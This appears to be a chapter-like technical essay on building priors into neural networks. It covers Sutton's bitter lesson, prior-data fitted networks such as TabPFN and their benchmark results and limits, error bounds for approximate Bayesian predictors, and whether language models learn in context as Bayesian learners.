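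The loss in performance from built-in symmetry can also be mild. *Amortised adaptive importance sampling* (2026) describes a network that learns to draw samples from probability distributions. Making the network equivariant to changes of scale helped it cope with modified families of distributions, but it lost some performance on the family it had trained on. The researchers suspect that the constraint discarded useful information about that family's typical scale.

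### The bitter lesson

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, gives the best-known argument against building in such knowledge. It has three premises:

1. The cost of a unit of computation keeps falling exponentially.
2. Researchers mostly work as if the amount of computation were fixed, in which case human knowledge would be one of the only ways to improve performance.
3. In slightly more time than a typical research project takes, far more computation becomes available.

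Sutton concludes from these and from 70 years of AI research that general methods that use computation are the most effective in the end.

The conclusion also assumes that computation can replace the knowledge a designer would have built in. This was largely true for photographs. With 303 million labelled examples, the vision transformers, which are the more general method, also needed less computation.

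One reply is that the argument concerns settings where data grow along with computation. A faster computer doesn't produce more measured protein structures, which can each take months or years of laboratory work. Computation can therefore be cheap, as the argument assumes, while examples remain scarce, and a correct constraint reduces the number of examples a network needs.

This reply is good but less decisive than it looks. AlphaFold 3 dropped its constraints even though measured structures were still scarce, because random rotations require only computation. And where examples come from calculations, cheaper computation produces more of them. NequIP was appealing in 2021 because it could learn from a hundred or so structures, but the collection from which Ngo and Ravanbakhsh took their 34 million structures holds 100 million.

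Their exponents challenge Sutton more directly, since they imply that extra computation makes the built-in knowledge more valuable. This effect may depend on the kind of knowledge. Rotational symmetry is exactly true of every molecule, whereas locality is only roughly true of photographs. An exact and general constraint doesn't limit a network as it grows, provided the network can still represent everything else it needs to.

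### What an architecture cannot yet express

Locality and shift symmetry are easy to build in because they only require setting some weights to zero and making others equal to each other. Gradient descent can then search freely among the networks that meet these constraints. Designers can guarantee other properties by fixing how the network computes its output. NequIP adds up messages from neighbouring atoms, so their order doesn't affect the result. Both of Brehmer and colleagues' networks averaged the predicted motion over each object and then moved the object as a whole, so it couldn't bend. In early tests this improved the predictions substantially.

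Unlike a built-in symmetry, a preference for short programs rules out no functions, and no known equations between weights pick out the functions with short descriptions. Networks with very different weights can compute the same function, and no general method finds the shortest program for a given function.

Architecture can build reuse into a network. A convolutional network applies the same filter across the whole image, and an LSTM applies the same weights to every symbol, much as a program repeats a line of code in a loop. But the designer has to decide in advance what the network will repeat, whereas Yang and Piantadosi's learner could put a loop anywhere in a program, or leave it out, depending on the strings it saw. Researchers have so far had to use a network's starting weights, training data or training objective to give it both that freedom and a preference for brevity.

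## Small data tables and networks trained on samples from a prior

A designer who can't build a prior into a network's architecture can still train the network on data sampled from that prior. Lake and colleagues' number-game network copied a Bayesian model almost exactly after training on 100,000 tasks sampled from it. *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (Müller, Hollmann and colleagues, 2021) had already described the general method and proved why it works, calling such a network a prior-data fitted network (PFN).

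Networks trained on samples from a prior have so far been used mainly on data tables, such as hospital records with one row per patient and one column to predict. Many tables are too small for a standard network to learn from. On OpenML, a large public online collection, 76% of the tables have fewer than 10,000 rows.

### Learning to predict hidden labels

A PFN is trained by repeating five steps:

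1. Draw a rule at random from the prior.
2. Use the rule to generate a small data set of inputs and labels.
3. Hide some of the labels.
4. Give a transformer the labelled examples together with the inputs whose labels are hidden. It outputs a probability for each possible label.
5. Adjust the weights to make the true hidden labels more probable, then discard the data set.

After training, the weights stay fixed. A user gives the network real examples instead of sampled ones and gets predictions in a single pass, a form of in-context learning. The designer only has to write a program that generates data sets, without calculating a posterior.

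The training loss is the average of

−log q(y | x, D)

where D is the set of labelled examples, x is a new input, y is its hidden label and q is the probability the network gives to that label. Let p(y | x, D) be the Bayesian prediction, the weighted vote of all rules. Among all the sampled data sets that contain exactly the examples D and the input x, the label y occurs with frequency p(y | x, D). For any given D and x, the average loss is therefore

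−Σ p log q = −Σ p log p + Σ p log(p/q)

with both sums over the possible labels. The first term on the right is the uncertainty in the Bayesian prediction itself, which the network can't change. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far q is from p. It is zero when the two are equal and positive otherwise. The loss is thus a constant plus the average divergence, and its minimum is the Bayesian prediction.

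Suppose, for example, that the oatmeal learner with eight single-feature rules has seen one labelled bowl, which was hot, bright, odourless and tasty. Four rules fit: always tasty, tasty when hot, tasty when bright, and tasty when odourless. A hot, bright, reeking bowl is tasty under three of them, so the Bayesian prediction is 3/4. A network that outputs 3/4 has an average loss of 0.81 bits on this question, and one that outputs 0.9 has a loss of 0.94 bits. The network can learn the right answer from how often the hidden label is "tasty", without listing the rules.

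Every training example is new, so the network can't overfit in the usual way, and a lower loss means predictions closer to the Bayesian ones. The prior-trained networks of McCoy and Griffiths, by contrast, kept changing their weights on the task itself and drifted away from their prior. The proof assumes that the network can represent the Bayesian prediction and that training reaches the minimum, and it covers only data sets that the prior could have produced.

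### How close the networks come

Müller and colleagues first tested the method on Gaussian processes, Bayesian models of smooth curves for which the exact prediction is easy to compute. The network's averages and error margins were almost indistinguishable from the exact ones, and they got closer with more training. *Universal priors* (2026) reports a similar check on a statistical estimation problem. With only 2, 5 or 10 possible sources for the data, the exact Bayesian answer was again easy to compute, and a trained transformer came very close to it.

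The method is more useful when the exact answer is impractical to compute. This is the case for a Bayesian neural network, which averages the predictions of many networks according to the posterior probability of their weights. Müller and colleagues' PFN approximated this average as well as a standard sampling method did and was about 10,000 times as fast.

They then used random networks of many shapes as a prior for real tables. On 20 tables, they gave each method 30 labelled rows and had it predict the labels of 70 others. The PFN had the best average rank among eight methods, 2.8 compared with 3.4 for XGBoost. XGBoost is a gradient-boosted tree method that adds up many small decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones. The PFN's predicted probabilities were off by 2.5 percentage points on average, compared with 6.6 for XGBoost.

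A crude prior can be enough when real examples are available to correct it. For Omniglot, Müller and colleagues wrote a 55-line program that draws characters from random straight strokes. They trained a network on these drawings and then on characters from the 30 background alphabets, and it matched the best methods on a version of the test with five examples of each character. The program contains far less knowledge of handwriting than Lake and colleagues' stroke model, but the test was easier than theirs, with five characters to choose from instead of 20.

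### A prior over tables

TabPFN applies the method to tables of many kinds. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, describe the version that made it widely known. Its prior assumes that the columns of a table are linked by cause and effect, and it generates each artificial table as follows:

1. Choose the number of rows and columns and the level of difficulty.
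2. Draw a random network of causes, in which arrows lead from causes to effects and never form a loop.
3. Give each arrow a random function, such as a small neural network, a decision tree or a division into categories, and add some noise.
4. For every row, feed random numbers into the causes at the top and work out everything that follows from them.
5. Pick some points in the network as the visible columns and another as the column to predict.
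6. Distort some columns, round others and remove some values, as happens in real tables.

Some columns are unrelated to the one being predicted, so the network learns to handle irrelevant information. Standard networks have difficulty with this, and Ng's result on rotation-invariant learners suggests one reason.

The prior contains no information specific to medicine or banking. It assigns higher probability to certain general forms of connection between variables, but not to any particular connection between, say, age and blood pressure. The architecture also makes the order of rows and columns irrelevant, because each cell of the table exchanges information with the other cells in its row and then with those in its column.

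The size of table that TabPFN can handle has grown quickly. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), a report by TabPFN's developer, Prior Labs, gives the size limits.

| Version | Rows | Columns | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 1,000 | 100 | 26 million |
| Version 2 (Hollmann and colleagues) | 10,000 | 500 | 7 or 11 million |
| TabPFN-3 | 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 53 or 58 million |
| TabPFN-3.5 | 1,000,000 | 6,000 | 220 million |

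Where two numbers appear, the smaller network predicts categories and the larger one predicts quantities.

### Results on small tables

Hollmann and colleagues compared version 2 with tree ensembles, standard networks and simpler methods on 57 real tables with up to 10,000 rows. They rescaled the scores on each table so that the best method got 1 and the worst got 0. CatBoost, another gradient-boosted tree method, was the strongest of the other methods.

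| Task | CatBoost, default | TabPFN, default | CatBoost, tuned | TabPFN, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting categories (29 tables) | 0.752 | 0.939 | 0.822 | 0.952 |
| Predicting quantities (28 tables) | 0.872 | 0.923 | 0.875 | 0.968 |

TabPFN's default version took 2.8 seconds on average to predict categories. It did better than any of the rival methods that were tuned by trying different settings for each table for up to four hours.

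The rescaling hides the size of the differences, since the best and worst methods on a table may have similar scores. An experiment in which Hollmann and colleagues removed training rows gives a more useful measure of sample efficiency. TabPFN did as well with half the rows as default CatBoost did with all of them. This twofold reduction in data is much smaller than the tenfold reduction that prior-training gave on artificial languages, but CatBoost is a much stronger baseline than the standard network used in that comparison, and its bias toward step-like rules already suits many tables.

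The lead over older methods also appears in newer tests. On TabArena, a benchmark of 51 tables, TabPFN-3.5 is 130 Elo points ahead of AutoGluon, which combines and tunes many models. This corresponds to winning about 68% of comparisons, and TabPFN-3.5 took a fifth of the time. The advantage may not extend to every field. *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* compares the two approaches on patient data.

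### Where TabPFN does worse

Version 2 had clear limits. Hollmann and colleagues themselves recommended tree methods for larger tables and for quantities that change in abrupt jumps.

*Beyond IID* (2026) looked for further weaknesses with BeyondArena, a benchmark of 142 tables. Most earlier benchmarks chose the test rows at random, so they resembled the training rows. BeyondArena also has grouped tests, where the test rows come from groups missing from the training data, such as a new hospital, and temporal tests, where they come from a later period. Networks pre-trained on tables did best on small tables with random splits. Tuned trees and standard networks still did better on grouped tests and on tables with more than 100,000 rows.

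A mismatched prior is a likely explanation for the results on grouped tests. Version 2 was trained on tables whose hidden labels belonged to randomly chosen rows, so its prior did not account for the possibility that a pattern might hold in one hospital and fail in the next. For TabPFN-3.5, Prior Labs added artificial tables in which the test rows come from a new group, and results on grouped tests improved. On tables with up to 100,000 rows, TabPFN-3.5 matched the best competing models on both grouped and temporal tests.

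This is suggestive but not conclusive. Prior Labs also doubled the width of the network and changed how it reads numbers, so nobody can tell how much the new prior contributed. The network also received the group labels on some of these tables, which differs slightly from the benchmark's usual procedure. Prior Labs revised the prior after BeyondArena exposed the weakness, so the improvement may be smaller on other kinds of grouped tables.

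Mismatch is a weaker explanation for the results on large tables. A million rows give even a learner with a poor prior plenty of evidence, and a network that trains on the table itself can keep improving with more computation. Part of the deficit in *Beyond IID* was also artificial, because the paper did not run two of the three pre-trained networks on tables with more than 100,000 training rows and filled in the missing scores with those of a basic tree method. TabPFN-3.5 did run on these tables and narrowed the gap, but tuned standard networks stayed ahead.

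### Small errors and rare tasks

A trained network never reaches the exact minimum of its loss. In *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, Li and Teng (2026) work out how much harm the remaining error can do. They start from a 2024 proposal by Grau-Moya and colleagues to approximate Solomonoff induction by training networks on the output of random computer programs of limited length and running time. Their theorems also hold for other priors over sources of data.

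Let w be the prior of the true source, and let η be the network's excess log loss over a whole sequence, in bits, averaged over the prior. Li and Teng measure error by adding up the squared differences between the predicted and the true probabilities. For an exact Bayesian learner, this total is at most 0.69 × log₂(1/w). For the network, they prove a limit of about

1.1 × (log₂(1/w) + η/w)

The table applies both formulas to a network with an excess loss of only 0.01 bits.

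| Prior of the true source | Limit for the exact Bayesian learner | Limit for the network |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| 1/1024 | 6.9 | 22 |
| 2⁻³⁰ | 21 | about 12 million |

A low prior on a source hardly affects the exact learner, but it may cause the network to fail completely on that source. A source with a prior of 1/1024 supplies about one in 1,024 training sequences, so even a large error on it barely raises the average loss. The network of Marinescu and colleagues had this problem with a rule that was rare among its training concepts.

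These are worst cases. Li and Teng prove that the η/w term is unavoidable in general, but a particular network may have smaller errors. If the tasks a network is used on are drawn from its training prior, the expected extra error is only about η.

Most users fall somewhere in between. If no task is more than C times as common in use as in training, the extra error grows at most in proportion to log C + Cη. If one training table in a thousand is grouped and a hospital has only grouped tables, C is 1,000. If no training table is grouped, no value of C is large enough and the theorem gives no guarantee. The theorem is about sequences, but the same reasoning applies to a table read row by row, and it supports Prior Labs' decision to add grouped tables.

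### When a network goes beyond its training tasks

A Bayesian learner can never learn a task to which its prior gives zero probability. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) found in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* that transformers can sometimes learn such tasks.

In experiments by Raventós and colleagues, each task was defined by eight hidden numbers. Each input was also eight numbers. To label it, they multiplied each number by the corresponding hidden number, summed the results, and added some noise. The transformer saw up to 16 labelled examples and had to predict the next label. The researchers drew a fixed set of M tasks from a bell-shaped distribution, trained the transformer only on those, and then tested it on new tasks from the same distribution.

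Two Bayesian learners serve as standards of comparison. One has a prior that contains only the M training tasks. It predicts with a weighted average of them, where the weight of a task with hidden numbers wᵢ is proportional to

exp(−(sum of squared errors of wᵢ on the examples) / 2σ²)

and σ² is the variance of the noise. The other learner has the full bell-shaped prior, so it can learn any task. Its estimate is that of ridge regression, which fits the examples while penalising large numbers:

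ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy

Here X holds the inputs, y holds the labels and I is the identity matrix.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the first learner and did poorly on new tasks. As the number of training tasks grew, it behaved more like ridge regression. The effect of training longer on the same tasks changed somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Below this threshold, longer training made the transformer more specialised to those tasks, while above it, longer training brought it closer to ridge regression.

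The network can't have succeeded just by having seen a training task similar to every new one. A grid of 32,768 tasks in eight dimensions has fewer than four values for each hidden number. When Raventós and colleagues raised the number of dimensions to 32, the threshold rose only to about 65,000 tasks, or fewer than two values for each hidden number.

In the basic setup, the network also saw 128 million sequences, or about 3,900 for each of 32,768 tasks, which gave it ample opportunity to learn the individual tasks. Ridge regression gives a slightly higher training loss than predicting from the exact list of training tasks, so the network learned new tasks only because it did not reach the minimum loss described in the proof for PFNs.

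The most plausible reason is the network's own inductive bias. One general formula is much simpler than a list of 32,768 tasks, so some form of simplicity bias would favour it. Similarly, Goodale and colleagues' networks became better at learning other artificial languages after practising on one. In both cases, the network's final prior depends on more than the sampled tasks. The paper's title calls the result "non-Bayesian", which is right relative to the training tasks, but the network still closely matches a Bayesian learner with a broader prior.

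### Are language models Bayesian learners?

A language model also predicts hidden items, the next tokens of a text, and Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026) apply the same argument to it in *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*. A large text collection mixes many sources, such as recipes, proofs and computer code. The predictor with the lowest possible loss infers from the text so far which source it comes from and weights its predictions accordingly. On this view, examples in a model's input act as evidence, and in-context learning approximates Bayes' rule.

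The argument describes an ideal model, so it needs testing on real ones. One test uses the martingale property, which requires a Bayesian learner's current prediction to equal the average of what it expects to predict after the next example. If the learner expected its prediction to rise on average, it should have raised it already. The oatmeal learner gives the hot, bright, reeking bowl a probability of 3/4. Suppose it is about to taste a hot, dull, odourless bowl, which has a 3/4 chance of being tasty. If that bowl is tasty, the prediction for the reeking one falls to 2/3, and if not, it rises to 1. The average is 3/4 × 2/3 + 1/4 × 1 = 3/4, which equals the current prediction.

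Genewein and colleagues report that Falck and others found systematic violations of this property in leading language models. *Everything Is Prediction* adds that the models' answers depend on the order of the examples, which shouldn't matter if the examples are independent draws from one source.

Genewein and colleagues reply that the theory predicts Bayesian behaviour only at the minimum of the loss, and that real models are some way from it. Another possible defence is that the order of sentences matters in most text, so a Bayesian learner with a realistic prior over documents might also be sensitive to the order of examples. But if any departure from Bayesian behaviour can count as an imperfect approximation or an unusual prior, the Bayesian account no longer predicts anything. The evidence supports the weaker claim that language models combine prior expectations with examples in a way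 that only partly follows Bayes' rule.

In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) tested this on recommendations. A model sees which options, such as flights, a user picks over several rounds, and has to infer the user's preferences. Someone who picks an expensive direct flight may dislike changing planes or may not mind the price, and later choices help show which. The language models did much worse than a Bayesian model of the same task.

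Qiu and colleagues then trained the language models to imitate the Bayesian model's predictions, and the language models became much better at updating on new choices. *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2026) describes the Bayesian model as optimal. The method is close to that of a PFN, except that a PFN learns from the hidden labels themselves. Both kinds of target can lead to the same predictions, but a Bayesian model's predictions are less noisy than one user's actual choice, and they are available only when someone can calculate them.

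The poor results before this training are evidence against the idea that language models are already good Bayesian learners in general. Part of the shortfall could come from a wrong prior about what travellers want, which would hurt even a perfect Bayesian learner. The improvement after training shows that the networks could update much better and that their earlier training had not taught them to.

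### Learning a prior from real data sets

TabPFN's designers had to invent a prior over tables. Rochussen and Fortuin (2026), in *Amortising Inference and Meta-Learning Priors in Neural Networks*, instead learn a prior from a collection of data sets. Their model takes a data set as input and outputs a probability distribution over the weights of a second network, which makes the predictions. Training on the whole collection also adjusts a single prior over these weights for all the data sets.

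Nobody knows in advance what to believe about a neural network's weights, which has long been a difficulty for Bayesian neural networks. The usual bell-shaped prior is chosen for convenience. When a network with this prior does badly, the fault could lie with the prior or with the approximations used to calculate the posterior. Learning a prior that suits the data addresses this difficulty and makes it easier to tell which is at fault.

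Rochussen and Fortuin's approach is closely related to MAML as Grant and colleagues interpret it, but it produces a distribution over weights for each task instead of a single set. Their model can also process a data set in parts, and they report that it can learn a prior from very little data. However, it needs real data sets of the relevant kind, which a designer with a good generator of synthetic data can do without.

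### The cost before the first example

Each training run of TabPFN version 2 used about 100 million artificial tables and took two weeks (336 hours) on eight consumer graphics cards. Tuning CatBoost for four hours on each of the 57 test tables would take 228 hours, so CatBoost would have been quicker for those tables alone, though on different hardware. The pre-training is worthwhile because anyone can reuse the weights on any number of later tables.

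Training on a smaller prior takes much less time. Müller and colleagues trained their network for tables with 30 labelled rows in just over three hours, and it then made predictions for all 20 tables in 13 seconds. Tuning and running XGBoost on the same tables took 21 hours.

Like the artificial languages, the artificial tables require computation but no data collection, and they contain no more information about real tables than the program that generates them. Training on another 100 million would bring the network closer to the Bayesian prediction for that prior, but it wouldn't improve the prior. The prior's information about real tables came from people who had worked with them. Müller and colleagues, for example, used six real tables to choose the settings of their prior.

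Predicting with the network can also be slow. With 10,000 training rows and ten columns, version 2 needed 0.2 seconds to predict a single new row, about a thousand times as long as CatBoost. TabPFN-3.5 can store its calculations on the training rows and reuse them, which keeps later predictions well under a second. But for tables with more than 128,000 rows, doubling the number of rows roughly quadruples the time for a full pass.
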